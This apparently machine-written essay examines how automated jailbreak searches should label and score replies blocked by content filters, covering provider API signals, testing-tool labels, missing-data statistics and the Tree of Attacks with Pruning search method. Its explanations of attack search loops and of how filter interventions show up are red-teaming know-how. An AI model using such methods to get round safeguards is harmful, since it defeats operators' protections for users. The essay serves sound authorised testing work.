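# How automated jailbreak search should treat responses blocked by content filters

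## Attack search, content filters and the ways a response can be withheld

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce text its developer trained it to refuse. Testers look for jailbreaks with the operator's permission so that the operator can fix the weaknesses they find. They increasingly automate this work with an attack search, a program that proposes test prompts, sends them to a system, scores the replies and uses the scores to choose the next prompts.

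Operators of commercial models usually add content filters, which are classifiers that can block a prompt before it reaches the model or withhold a reply the model has already written. The search needs a score to continue, and a withheld reply gives it nothing to score. Its programmer can record the attempt as a failed attack, record a missing value and leave the attempt out of the averages, or treat the block itself as evidence about the system. This choice affects both the success rate that the tester reports and the weaknesses that the search goes on to find. All three options assume the program has detected that a filter withheld the reply. Often it hasn't, because a filter's intervention can look like a network fault, a polite refusal or an empty string.

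### The search loop

Every attack search repeats four steps. It first proposes a prompt, usually by varying an earlier one or by drawing on a strategy, meaning a family of test prompts that it can try again. It then queries the target system with that prompt. Next, a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another language model) decides whether the reply is harmful. Finally, the search updates by using the judge's score to decide what to propose next. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the judge as a function that takes a harmful goal G and the system's output, and returns 1 if the output fulfils the goal and 0 if it does not. Many tools use a finer scale between 0 and 1.

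Search methods differ mainly in how they use scores to choose what to try next. A pruning search grows a tree of prompt variants and cuts the branches that score badly. A bandit search keeps a running average of the scores for each strategy, or "arm", and divides its next attempts between arms with high averages and arms it has hardly tried. A reinforcement-learning search trains an attacker model with the score as its reward, which makes it more likely to produce prompts like those that scored well. An evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts, then mutates and recombines the highest scorers to produce the next generation.

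In all four, the score is most of what carries over from one round to the next. If a program records a 0 because a server timed out, a pruning search cuts an untested branch, and a bandit search lowers the average of a strategy that may work well. With a fixed set of test prompts, a mislabelled attempt would make only one entry in the final tally wrong, but in these searches it also affects later attempts.

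### A model between two filters

The target system is the model under test together with any filters around it. Xin and colleagues put the arrangement in one line, with P for the prompt and LLM for the language model:

Filter( LLM( Filter(P) ) )

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. The inner filter checks the prompt, P. If it finds nothing wrong, it returns P unchanged and the model generates a reply, LLM(P). The outer filter then checks that reply and either returns it or withholds it. A filter that withholds a text returns an empty symbol, ⊥, or a prewritten message in its place. Under this definition, an attack succeeds only if the inner filter passes the prompt, the outer filter passes the reply, and the judge returns 1 for the final output.

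Xin and colleagues needed the definition to measure how many published attacks filters catch, but it also helps show where information gets lost. A tester who receives ⊥ can't tell from the symbol which filter produced it. If it was the inner filter, the model never saw the prompt, and the attempt gives no direct evidence of how the model would have answered. If it was the outer filter, the model wrote a response and a classifier blocked it. If the operator has chosen to return a substitute message instead of ⊥, the tester receives a sentence of ordinary English and may not realize that a filter produced it.

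Real filters are also less clear-cut than a function with two possible results. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rates text in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm) at four levels of severity. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that customers can set the blocking threshold separately for each category, and separately for prompts and replies. A block therefore means that a rating reached a threshold someone chose. The ratings can be badly wrong. In a post titled *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer reported that the filter had detected medium-severity sexual content in an instruction to ask French speakers whether they prefer the formal or the informal "you".

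### Telling the outcomes apart

A poorly written search program treats at least six different outcomes as the same: a blocked input, a blocked output, a reply cut off partway, a block disguised as an ordinary refusal, a genuine refusal, and a technical error. The large cloud providers' documentation gives harmless examples of most of these.

A tutorial from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, illustrates both input and output blocks. The reader sets up a guardrail, which is a configurable filter, to forbid the topic of heavy metal music. When the reader requests a playlist of two heavy metal songs, the guardrail blocks the input. The usage counter in the response shows zero input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the model never ran. A request to list all genres of rock music passes because it contains nothing forbidden,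 but the model's list mentions heavy metal, so the guardrail withholds it as an output block.

What the tester can observe depends on the provider. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* distinguishes the two cases by HTTP status code, where 400 means the request was faulty and 200 means it succeeded. For its Gemini models, Google Cloud distinguishes them by which fields of the response are empty.

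| Provider | Input block | Output block |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | status 400, error code `content_filter` | status 200, `finish_reason` reads `content_filter` |
| Google Cloud | `promptFeedback` gives the reason; no `candidates` field | `candidates` present but without `content`; `finishReason` gives the reason |
| AWS | `stopReason` reads `guardrail_intervened`; optional trace has an input assessment | same `stopReason`; optional trace has an output assessment |

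Input and output blocks can still be hard to tell apart. Azure's sample error for a blocked prompt contains the message "The response was filtered", so a program that searches the message text will record an input block as an output block. On AWS, the tester has to turn on the trace. Without it, the tester has little evidence beyond the wording of the message and the token count.

A reply cut off part-way is neither complete nor fully withheld. Microsoft's *Content streaming* gives the example of a user who asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" while Azure streams the model's output and runs the filter alongside. Some of the lyrics arrive before the stream stops with the label `content_filter` and a note that the filter has detected protected text. Microsoft guarantees this signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, so the user may already have read part of the text the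 filter is meant to withhold. The tester now has both a partial reply and a block label. If the search program keeps only the text, the judge will receive a fragment as if it were a whole reply, while keeping only the label discards evidence of what the model produced.

The label may also be absent. Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, described GPT-4 replies that broke off under the same asynchronous setting but were labelled `stop`, which normally marks a finished answer. The replies were complete when Eley returned to the default setting. Eley saw this only with custom search data attached, and one user's report about one configuration is thin evidence. Testers still have reason to check a few replies by eye before they trust the label.

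When the guardrail stops the request for a heavy metal playlist, the user sees a disguised block: "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." The person who configured the guardrail wrote that message, so a judge who sees only the text will wrongly record a refusal by the model. Only the `stopReason` field and the trace show that the guardrail intervened. However, a `stopReason` of `guardrail_intervened` doesn't always mean the reply was blocked. AWS also returns it when a filter masks names and email addresses but lets the rest of the reply through, so a program that discards everything with that label will also discard readable replies.

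A genuine refusal comes from the model. If a tester asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" with no copyright filter in place, the model may say it can't reproduce them and offer a summary. The tester receives a complete reply that has status 200 and ends normally, and its text is direct evidence of how the model behaves.

The word "refusal" can mean that a classifier blocked a reply or that the model itself declined. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three cases. When a classifier stops a reply, the response arrives with status 200, sometimes with a little text already in it, and its `stop_reason` field is `refusal`. When a prompt fails an input check, the server returns an error in the 400 range. When the model itself declines, the tester gets ordinary text without the `refusal` label. Anthropic also warns developers that monitoring based on error rates will miss the classifier's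 interventions, and that a batch job lists requests stopped by the classifier among its succeeded results.

The remaining category is technical errors, in which an attempt produces no usable reply for reasons unrelated to its content. A tester who sends too many requests in a minute, even harmless ones, receives status 429 ("too many requests") instead of an answer. An expired login or a server that takes too long can also prevent a reply. These errors are usually easy to recognise, but a block can look like one. When the security company Palo Alto Networks' firewall for AI applications detected a threat, it used to drop the data and reset the connection. Applications could not tell this from a network failure and kept retrying. The company's *Custom Error Response* describes the remedy, a distinct reply with its own HTTP code and an identifier that the operator can look up in the logs.

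Testers can also make the opposite mistake, reporting that an attack got past a working filter when the response was never filtered. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete unfiltered, with status 200 and a normal ending. The only trace is an error note inside the field for the filter's results. A harmful reply that arrives this way shows a weakness in the model and an outage in the filter. Promptfoo's *Testing and Validating Guardrails* warns that the widely used testing tool does not consistently preserve this state as an error, and advises testers to inspect the exported details when the result matters to a release decision.

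### How testing tools label blocks and errors

An error and a block both leave the tester without a reply, but they should be handled differently. A rate-limit error, for example, depends on traffic, so the same prompt will probably get through a minute later, and the failed attempt reveals nothing about the target's defences. A block means that a filter in the target system examined the prompt or the reply and stopped it. The tester should repeat errors and drop them if they persist, but keep blocks in the record as blocks. The search can later treat blocks as failures, missing values or evidence, but none of these choices will fix the data if blocks and errors are already mixed.

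Retrying a blocked request is mostly pointless. Anthropic notes that the same request to the same model is usually blocked again, and that a conversation that simply continues after a classifier intervenes will keep triggering it. Ten blocks in one conversation may therefore amount to only one independent observation, and counting them as ten will make the search's results look far more certain than they are.

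PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red teaming (attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses), follows the rule at its lowest level. Microsoft's *Exception Handling Guidelines* tell developers to retry after a rate limit or an empty reply, to log a content-filter error without retrying, and to let unknown errors surface. A helper function, documented in *pyrit.exceptions.handle_bad_request_exception*, raises an error if a rejected request does not match the known signs of a content filter, so the request is not recorded as a block.

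PyRIT records filter blocks separately from model refusals, but its refusal scorer combines them. The scorer marks any reply with the error type `blocked` as a refusal, without consulting a model, and gives the reason "Content was filtered, constituting a refusal." Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer* explains that judges rating severity tended to give high scores to refusals that mentioned the forbidden subject, so Microsoft added a separate check for refusals. The check also counts off-topic replies as refusals, such as a guacamole recipe given in answer to a question about how renewable energy works. Combining these categories is harmless when the aim is to keep worthless replies from the severity judge, since they all contain little to rate. But it misleads anyone who reads the refusal count as the number of times the model declined. The underlying message keeps its `blocked` mark, so a tester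 who knows to look for it can still separate filter blocks from the model's own refusals.

The distinction can be lost permanently when results are passed to another tool. Security teams use DefectDojo to collect findings from many tools, and DefectDojo's *PyRIT* describes how it imports PyRIT's results. A successful attack becomes a high-severity finding, and an undetermined one becomes a low-severity finding. An infrastructure error such as a timeout appears for information only, because the attack never finished and so established nothing about the target. DefectDojo does not import failed attacks, because it treats them as tests that the target passed by refusing. This treats errors correctly. But if PyRIT records an attack as failed because a filter blocked every reply, the attack leaves no entry in DefectDojo, and a reader of the findings cannot tell whether the model refused or the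 filter blocked its replies. Older results need extra care because an earlier version of PyRIT's source code defined only success, failure and undetermined, with no outcome for errors.

Palo Alto Networks makes the distinction explicit in its AI security product, Prisma AIRS. Whoever connects a target to the testing service writes a small adapter, which can send four signals described in the company's *Error Signals*. After a rate limit, the platform waits and retries; after a failed login, it discards the stored credentials and retries once; after a general target error, it retries; and after a filter intervenes, it records the turn as filtered and does not retry. The company calls the filter signal the most valuable of the four because the platform cannot on its own recognise a filtered reply that arrives with status 200. Only somebody who knows what the target's responses look like can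 write the rule for detecting one. This seems right, and it means that label quality depends less on the search algorithm than on a few lines of adapter code that few readers of the final report will see.

Those few lines are easy to get wrong. Promptfoo's *Handling Multiple Response Types* covers a target that returns either a message or, when a guardrail blocks the exchange, an error text about violated policies. Its suggested one-line solution uses the error text whenever there is no normal response. The test then runs without error, but the judge reads the guardrail's notice as if it were the model's response. A better option in Promptfoo is for the adapter to set a guardrail flag for the input or the output, but if the adapter supplies no guardrail data, Promptfoo assumes that no filter acted. *Empty Output*, from Mindgard, another testing company, warns that empty replies may also lead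 its system to misclassify the result.

The words "failed" and "blocked" mean different things in different tools. In the software of the testing company Dreadnode, failed trials are those that hit rate limits, malformed inputs or timeouts, so the label doesn't show whether the target resisted. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing AI agents, the report's "blocked" column counts refused turns that one particular strategy rolled back and tried again. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* explains that each attack ends as breached, defended or errored, and that the success rate excludes errored attacks. In the sample report with one error, three of the other five attacks succeeded, a rate of 60%. Counting the error as a successful defence would have lowered the rate to 50%. An errored attack still has its `passed` field set to true, so a script that reads that field and ignores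 the state will count a crashed target as secure.

### What the testing program cannot see

Good labels describe what came back to the tester, but AI agents also read documents, send emails and change records on a user's behalf, so much of what matters happens outside the response. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, built a benchmark around this problem. They ran four automated red-teaming services, including PyRIT and Promptfoo, against ten real agent applications, and used an independent checking program, called an oracle, to decide from logs and application records whether a violation had occurred. They did not rely on the services' own verdicts because the feedback a service receives may reveal only part of the execution. An agent may say it has disclosed private data when it sent none, or cause damage without reporting it. In one scenario, the agent has to summarise a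 shopper's recent orders, and the oracle checks the outgoing email rather than the summary to see whether customer data has left.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same caution to missing results. A timeout or failed delivery does not show that the agent resisted, so they recorded each run's status alongside the oracle's finding and excluded ten invalid or incomplete attempts, leaving 552 runs to analyse. They take even a completed run without a violation to show only that the service did not demonstrate the attack under the test conditions.

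Their argument concerns agents in general, but it applies especially to output filters. An agent can send an email before writing its reply. If a filter then withholds the reply, the attack search receives a response correctly labelled as blocked, even though the email has already been sent.

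## What a blocked response leaves unknown

How a correctly labelled block should be counted depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester wants to know whether the deployed system delivered harm, a block means it did not, as long as no text streamed out and no agent acted before the filter intervened. If the tester wants to know whether the model would have complied had no filter acted, the block is a missing value. A search program choosing what to try next can use the block as evidence about both the filter and the strategy.

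A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. A tester tries two strategies 100 times each against a model with an output filter. No attempt ends in a technical error, and the judge makes no mistakes.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Output blocks | 80 | 10 |
| Answers | 20 | 90 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 18 |
| Delivered success rate | 10% | 18% |
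| Answered-only success rate | 50% | 20% |

The delivered success rate is the number of harmful replies that reached the user divided by all valid attempts, including blocked ones. By this measure, B looks nearly twice as dangerous as A. The answered-only success rate divides the same replies by only the attempts that were not blocked, and it is much higher for A. Both rates are calculated correctly. The tester might also want the model compliance rate, the share of attempts on which the model would have produced a harmful reply if no filter had acted, but the table doesn't contain enough information to calculate it.

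### What a success rate estimates

Both rows can be right because they estimate different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a defined quantity, which statisticians call an estimand. It gives the example of a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the first figure were survival after two years and the second survival after three, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part. Likewise, two success rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable, a condition the paper calls conceptual coherence. The paper also requires measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures the quantity the tester has in mind.

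The paper's main example, which doesn't involve filters, is an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another on the same model. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 replies to each harmful request, picked the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if that reply was harmful. For the second, they generated one reply per request. A request with only a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap could come from how successes were counted.

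The counting rule also affects the results for strategies A and B. If all 100 attempts in each column pursued the same harmful goal, a tester who counted goals would report 100% for both strategies, and the result would not reflect the 80 blocks.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define the estimand by specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals the test covers and the conditions of the test. The filter is one of those conditions, because a model's success rate with a filter doesn't estimate its success rate without one, or vice versa. Xin and colleagues similarly object that earlier jailbreak evaluations tested models without the filters they are deployed with.

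The answered-only rate is the hardest of the three to interpret. It measures how often a reply is harmful given that it got through the filter, which is seldom what readers take "success rate" to mean. Its denominator depends on how the filter reacts to each strategy, so A's 50% describes the 20 attempts that got through and B's 20% describes 90, and these may be very different kinds of attempt.

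Drug-trial statisticians face a similar problem when patients die, stop taking the drug or switch to another before anyone can measure the outcome. ICH, the international body that sets standards for drug trials, calls these intercurrent events and requires the description of the estimand to reflect them. A summary from ECRIN, a European clinical research network, lists several strategies for this, two of which also suit blocked responses. A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, for instance by counting a patient who stops treatment as a treatment failure. The delivered success rate treats blocks this way. In a hypothetical strategy, the outcome of interest is what would have happened without the event, as it is for the model compliance rate.

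ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from data that are missing because a patient withdrew from the study or lost contact with it. The analysis has to handle missing data without changing the question. In an attack search, a timeout is missing data whichever rate the tester wants to measure, but a block is missing data only if the tester wants the compliance rate.

### Missing, censored and truncated data

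Statisticians distinguish three kinds of incomplete data. A value is missing when the log contains the attempt but not its outcome. It is censored when the log gives only a range. For example, if a patient is still alive when a three-year trial ends, the researchers know only that the survival time is at least three years. Data are truncated when outcomes of a certain kind never enter the log, so nobody can tell how many there were.

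A single output block can lead to censored, missing and truncated data. When Azure blocks a reply, the tester learns that the severity rating reached the customer's threshold but perhaps not by how much it exceeded it, so the rating is censored. If the filter stopped the reply while it was streaming, its length is censored too. The judge's verdict on the full reply is missing. If the tester's software then discards unsuccessful attempts before passing on the results, as DefectDojo does when importing PyRIT results, the next reader gets truncated data.

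Truncation loses the most information. Someone who receives only A's 20 answers can calculate only the 50%, because the delivered success rate needs the 80 blocks in its denominator. If the blocks are missing values instead, the tester knows how many there are and can use that count to put limits on the compliance rate.

### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

What a tester can infer about missing values depends on why they are missing. The standard classification goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin:

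- Data are **missing completely at random** if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the data. Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, give the example of a power outage that erases records.
- Data are **missing at random** if the chance of a gap may depend on what the log contains but, given that, does not depend on the missing value itself.
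- Data are **missing not at random** if the chance of a gap still depends on the missing value after the analyst has taken everything in the log into account.

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps it describes can be entirely predictable. For example, if a filter blocked every prompt containing the word "chlorine" and no others, the blocked responses would be missing at random, provided the log contained the prompts.

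Statisticians have also used "missing at random" in two senses. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that Rubin's 1976 definition covers only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred, while most later authors meant a stronger condition covering every pattern that could have occurred. Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print over a data set with no missing values. Heitjan called the data missing at random because nothing was missing, while Diggle said they were not because the chance of observing a value depended on the value.

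The same puzzle arises in an attack search when an output filter happens to block nothing in a short run. The data then satisfy Rubin's definition, although the same filter might withhold half the harmful replies in the next run. A tester who wants a method that works from one run to the next needs the stronger condition. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses that condition because it justifies claims about how an estimator behaves over repeated samples. The paper also stresses that the condition always refers to a chosen set of variables, so whether a blocked reply is missing at random depends on what else the tester has recorded.

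### Why the filter's position matters

An input filter runs before the model writes a reply, so two attempts with the same prompt have the same chance of being blocked, whatever the model would have written. The blocked replies are therefore missing at random, given the full prompt.

Methods that assume data are missing at random are of limited practical use here. They fill each gap using similar attempts that got an answer. If "similar" means "having the same prompt", the tester needs at least one case in which that prompt got through, and there are none if the filter always blocks it. Mathur and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming positivity, meaning that a complete record must have some chance of occurring whatever values the variables take. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text violates this assumption for every prompt it blocks.

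The tester can still use a looser comparison, such as with other prompts from the same strategy, but the argument from timing no longer applies. An input filter is likely to block the most explicit prompts in a strategy, which the model may also be more likely to refuse. If so, the compliance rate on the prompts that got through would overstate how often the model would have complied with the blocked ones.

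An output filter acts after the model has written its reply, and passes or blocks the reply based on its text. If a tester sends the same prompt twice, the model may refuse the first time and comply the second, and the filter may pass the refusal and block the harmful answer. The prompt can't explain why only one outcome is missing, since it was the same both times. The outcome is missing because of what the reply contained, which makes it "missing not at random" in statistical terms.

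*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a defence that returns the model's answer to the same model in a new conversation, without the user's prompt, and asks whether the answer is harmful. If the model judges that it is, the user gets a refusal instead. The prompt can affect this decision only by affecting the answer, so the tester would need to see the answer to explain the block, but the defence has removed it.

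Some filters receive the whole conversation, such as the "exchange classifiers" tested in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which judge the prompt and the reply together. A reply blocked by such a filter is still not missing at random, because the verdict varies with the reply even when the prompt is held fixed. An input filter that receives the earlier turns of a conversation decides before the new reply exists, so a reply it prevents is missing at random, provided the tester has logged the entire conversation.

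The same work also tests a probe, a simple classifier that takes the protected model's internal activations as input instead of text. If the probe uses only activations from when the model is processing the prompt, its block resembles an input block, because those activations carry no information about the random choices the model will make while writing. Once the probe also uses activations from the reply, it behaves like an output filter.

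Filters also block some harmless text. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), input and output classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry-related user queries that the model itself had not refused, and the paper treats these as false positives. But false positives make the missing values random only if the filter blocks harmless replies at the same rate as harmful ones. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful replies and 3% of harmless ones, whether a reply is blocked still depends heavily on whether it is harmful, which is the missing value.

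False positives mean a tester can't assume that every blocked reply was harmful. They are also hard to correct for, because the error rate depends on the subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets its filters to refuse 0.1% of an ordinary collection of chatbot conversations, but still finds that the probe flags harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier does. Test prompts from an attack search are even less like ordinary conversation, so the 0.1% rate may not apply to them.

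Mathur and colleagues show that adjusting for an extra variable can make estimates of the missing outcomes worse, even when that variable is fully recorded. For example, an operator's monitoring system might raise an alert whenever an input filter blocks a prompt, and also whenever a harmful reply gets out. If an analyst matches each blocked attempt with answered attempts that had the same prompt and also raised an alert, all the matches will be harmful replies, because harmless replies raise no alert. The analyst will then conclude that the model would have complied every time. Matching on the prompt alone would have given the right answer, as long as that prompt sometimes got through the filter. Mathur and colleagues' advice is roughly to keep fully recorded variables that help cause the outcome or the gap, such as the prompt, and to leave out those with only a non-causal association.

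### Worst-case bounds

If output blocks are missing not at random, the tester can't work out A's compliance rate from the answers. It is still possible to say how high and how low the rate could be. The compliance rate has two parts:

compliance rate = (harmful answers + harmful blocked replies) ÷ all attempts

For A, the tester knows of 10 harmful answers in 100 attempts. The number of harmful blocked replies is unknown, but it must be between 0 and 80. A's compliance rate is therefore at least 10 ÷ 100, or 10%, and at most (10 + 80) ÷ 100, or 90%. For B, the same calculation gives a range from 18% to 28%. The width of each range equals the share of attempts that the filter blocked.

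These ranges are worst-case bounds. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1989) showed that if an outcome has a known minimum and maximum, its average has a simple bound even when some of the outcomes are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the idea to statisticians in the 1950s who worried about people not answering surveys. The bounds also apply to input blocks, where the model never wrote a reply and the missing value is what it would have written. Manski treats such counterfactual outcomes the same way.

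Unlike a confidence interval, which reflects sampling error, a worst-case bound does not narrow with more attempts if the filter keeps blocking the same share of replies. If the tester ran strategy A 10,000 times, the filter blocked 8,000 replies, and half of the other 2,000 were harmful, the bound would still run from 10% to 90%. With only 100 attempts, sampling error would add about six percentage points at each end.

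People often complain that the bounds are too wide to be useful. The survey statistician Cochran came to think so, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly notes that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often can't rule out zero. For example, A's compliance rate could be anywhere from 18 percentage points below B's to 72 points above it, so the bounds don't establish which strategy the model is more vulnerable to.

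Manski replies that a wide bound accurately describes what the data can support, and that researchers who report a single number have usually relied on an assumption nobody has reason to believe. His leading example is the assumption that data are missing at random. Here it would mean that A's blocked replies were harmful as often as its answers, 50% of the time, so the compliance rate would also be 50%. A tester who presents an answered-only success rate as a fact about the model makes this assumption, perhaps without noticing. It is a strange assumption to make about an output filter, which is designed to treat harmful replies differently.

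One moderate assumption a tester might be able to defend is that the filter does at least slightly better than chance, so that blocked replies are harmful at least as often as answered ones. A's compliance rate would then be 50–90% and B's 20–28%. These ranges don't overlap, so A is clearly ahead. The assumption is reasonable for a good filter, but it can fail for a particular strategy. If a strategy fills the model's replies with alarming vocabulary and little substance, the filter may block the empty replies and pass the harmful ones that are written plainly.

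Another option is to assume a limit on the share of missing outcomes whose absence depends on the outcome itself. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) does this for treatment effects. In one example, capping that share at 80% narrows the bounds to about 0.03 to 0.29, which excludes zero. To do the same for A and B, the tester would have to believe that some blocks are unrelated to harmfulness, perhaps because the filter matched a protected song lyric. If at most half of the blocks in each strategy depended on harmfulness, the ranges would be 30–70% for A and 19–24% for B. The cap is hard to justify, since a tester who hasn't read any of the blocked replies has little basis for choosing one half over nine tenths.

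A tester can also combine results from several filters. In Manski's example, the survival rates of three doctors' patients lie somewhere in the ranges 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40–70%, doesn't affect this result. The same method could work with different output filters around the same model, because an output filter doesn't change what the model writes in a single exchange. The prompts, model version and settings would all have to match.

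### Observe-only mode

The most direct solution is to run the filter in observe-only mode, where it records its verdict but withholds nothing, so the tester receives both the reply and the verdict. Suppose the tester does this for the 200 attempts in the example and finds that 60 of A's 80 blocked replies were harmful, as were 2 of B's 10. The compliance rate is then (10 + 60) ÷ 100, or 70%, for A and (18 + 2) ÷ 100, or 20%, for B. The model is far more vulnerable to A, even though the filter let through fewer harmful replies for A (10) than for B (18).

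The log is also consistent with the opposite result. If none of A's blocked replies had been harmful, its compliance rate would be 10%, half of B's. The filter would have had to block 80 of A's 90 harmless replies and none of its 10 harmful ones. That would be a remarkable failure, but the original table doesn't rule it out. Only 11 of A's 80 blocked replies would have to be harmful for its rate to exceed B's 20%, and 19 for it to exceed the highest rate B could have had.

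The same filter left replies missing at random for strategy B but not for strategy A. It blocked 2 of B's 20 harmful replies and 8 of its 80 harmless ones, which is 10% of each. Blocking was therefore unrelated to harm, and B's answered-only rate of 20% matches its compliance rate. For A, the filter blocked 60 of 70 harmful replies (86%) and 20 of 30 harmless ones (67%), so the answered-only rate of 50% is 20 points below the compliance rate of 70%. The tester could not have learned of this difference from the blocked log.

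Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge who misses harmful replies more often for one jailbreak method than for another can make equally effective methods look different. A tester who wants the compliance rate but records every block as a failure is in effect using such a judge. The tester counts 10 of A's 70 harmful replies and 18 of B's 20, which alone is enough to reverse the ranking.

Several commercial filters can report what they detect without blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode", which takes no action but lists the guardrail's findings in the trace. Customers set the action for prompts and replies separately, so a tester who switches only replies to detect mode will still have prompts blocked. Google Cloud's filter, Model Armor, offers "inspect only" and "inspect and block" modes, but with Gemini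 models the customer has to turn on logging to see the results. On Azure, Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* describes an "annotate mode" for optional filters such as the one for protected text, and the response lists findings for the prompt and the reply separately. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, most customers can't turn off the default filter and must apply for approval if they want only annotations.

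AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each safety check without blocking anything. The tester can use these scores to calculate, from a single set of replies, how much harm the system would deliver at any threshold the operator chooses.

Observe-only results need care when the search adapts to replies. A reply that the filter would have withheld gives the program information it wouldn't have had in the deployed system, so its later prompts will differ. Multi-turn conversations diverge in the same way. The tester can avoid this by first running the search with the filter on, then replaying the prompts in observe-only mode without letting the search react. The replay should include the prompts that got answers the first time, because the model may reply differently on a second try. If the target is an agent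 that can send emails or change records, the replay should run in an isolated environment, because observe-only mode won't stop a harmful action.

If an operator won't allow observe-only mode for a whole test, using it for a random sample of attempts is still valuable. Manski regards an ideal randomised experiment as perhaps the only setting where researchers agree that missing at random is credible, because the experimenter's random assignment determines which outcomes go unobserved. A tester can do the same by choosing at random, before each attempt, whether the filter will block or only observe. Twenty observed attempts with strategy A would be enough to estimate a compliance rate of 70% to within about 20 percentage points either way. That range is half as wide as the worst-case bound from 100 ordinary attempts, and it keeps narrowing as the tester adds observed attempts.

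## Scoring a block as a failed attack

The simplest way to handle a block is to score it like a refusal, with a reward of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many search programs do this by accident, because the judge misclassifies the filter's message as a refusal. But there is a decent argument for doing it on purpose.

### The argument for zero

The argument has three premises:

1. The tester wants to find attacks that deliver harm through the deployed system.
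2. A blocked attempt delivers no harm.
3. The search should score each attempt by the harm it delivers.

It follows that a blocked attempt should score zero.

Whether the tester wants to find delivered harm depends on the job. A bank testing its customer chatbot before launch may not care what the model writes behind the filter, as long as customers never see it. A developer who sells the same model to companies with weaker filters, or none, also needs to know the model compliance rate, so the argument for scoring a block as a failed attack doesn't apply there.

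A blocked attempt delivers no harm, apart from the exceptions already noted, streamed text and agents' actions. Those attempts need a judge who can see what got out, but they are no reason to avoid giving zero to an attempt that delivered nothing.

The disputable premise is that the search should score attempts by delivered harm. The best argument for it is that any other rule rewards the search for the wrong thing. If a block earned partial credit, on the theory that the filter must have stopped something bad, the search could raise its score by triggering the filter, whatever the model had written. Even a false positive, like the one from Azure's filter on the French "you", would count as progress. The search can't exploit a score of zero in this way, and the tester doesn't have to guess what a withheld reply contained.

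Scoring a block as zero also gives the search the right final goal. If a program could try every possible attack many times, the attack with the highest average score under this rule would be the one that delivers harm most often. But a real program has only a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, and nearly all the early ones fail, so it must use differences among the failures to decide what to try next.

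### What a zero leaves out

For strategy A in the earlier example, the model complied in 60 of the 80 blocked attempts, and only the filter prevented those 60 from succeeding. Scoring blocks as failures gives these attempts a zero, the same score as a prompt the model would always refuse.

Judges often use a graded scale so that they can score some failures higher than others. The scale in Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* runs from 0.0 for a refusal to 1.0, with 0.3 for a reply that engages or leaks something helpful without doing what the attacker wanted. A search can use that 0.3 to tell a promising prompt from an unpromising one. If a filter withholds both replies, the judge has nothing to grade and both prompts get 0.0.

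A blocked harmful reply is a near miss only if some variation of the prompt would produce a harmful reply that the filter misses. If the filter catches that kind of reply every time, varying the prompt won't help, however willing the model is, and zero is the right score. Strategy A's blocked replies were plainly near misses, since 10 of the model's 70 harmful replies got through. But 80 zeros give the search no way to distinguish the two cases.

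The problem gets worse as success gets rarer. If a strategy delivers harm once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a batch of 12 is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If every failure scores zero, the other 89% of batches score the same as batches from a strategy that never works.

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

How much this matters depends on how the search uses its scores. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The models it was built to test are long out of date, but testing tools still include TAP, and its use of scores is easy to follow.

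TAP uses two language models besides the target: an attacker, which writes prompts, and an evaluator, which checks and scores them. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes several variations of every prompt still in the tree. In the main experiments it wrote four.
2. The evaluator checks whether each new prompt still asks for the information in the original request. TAP deletes the prompts that have drifted off topic before it sends anything to the target.
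3. TAP sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator rates each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If more than ten prompts remain, TAP keeps the ten with the highest scores and deletes the rest. It breaks ties arbitrarily.

The search stops after ten rounds if it has found nothing. When the attacker writes the next variation, it can read the history of its branch, including earlier prompts, the target's replies and their scores.

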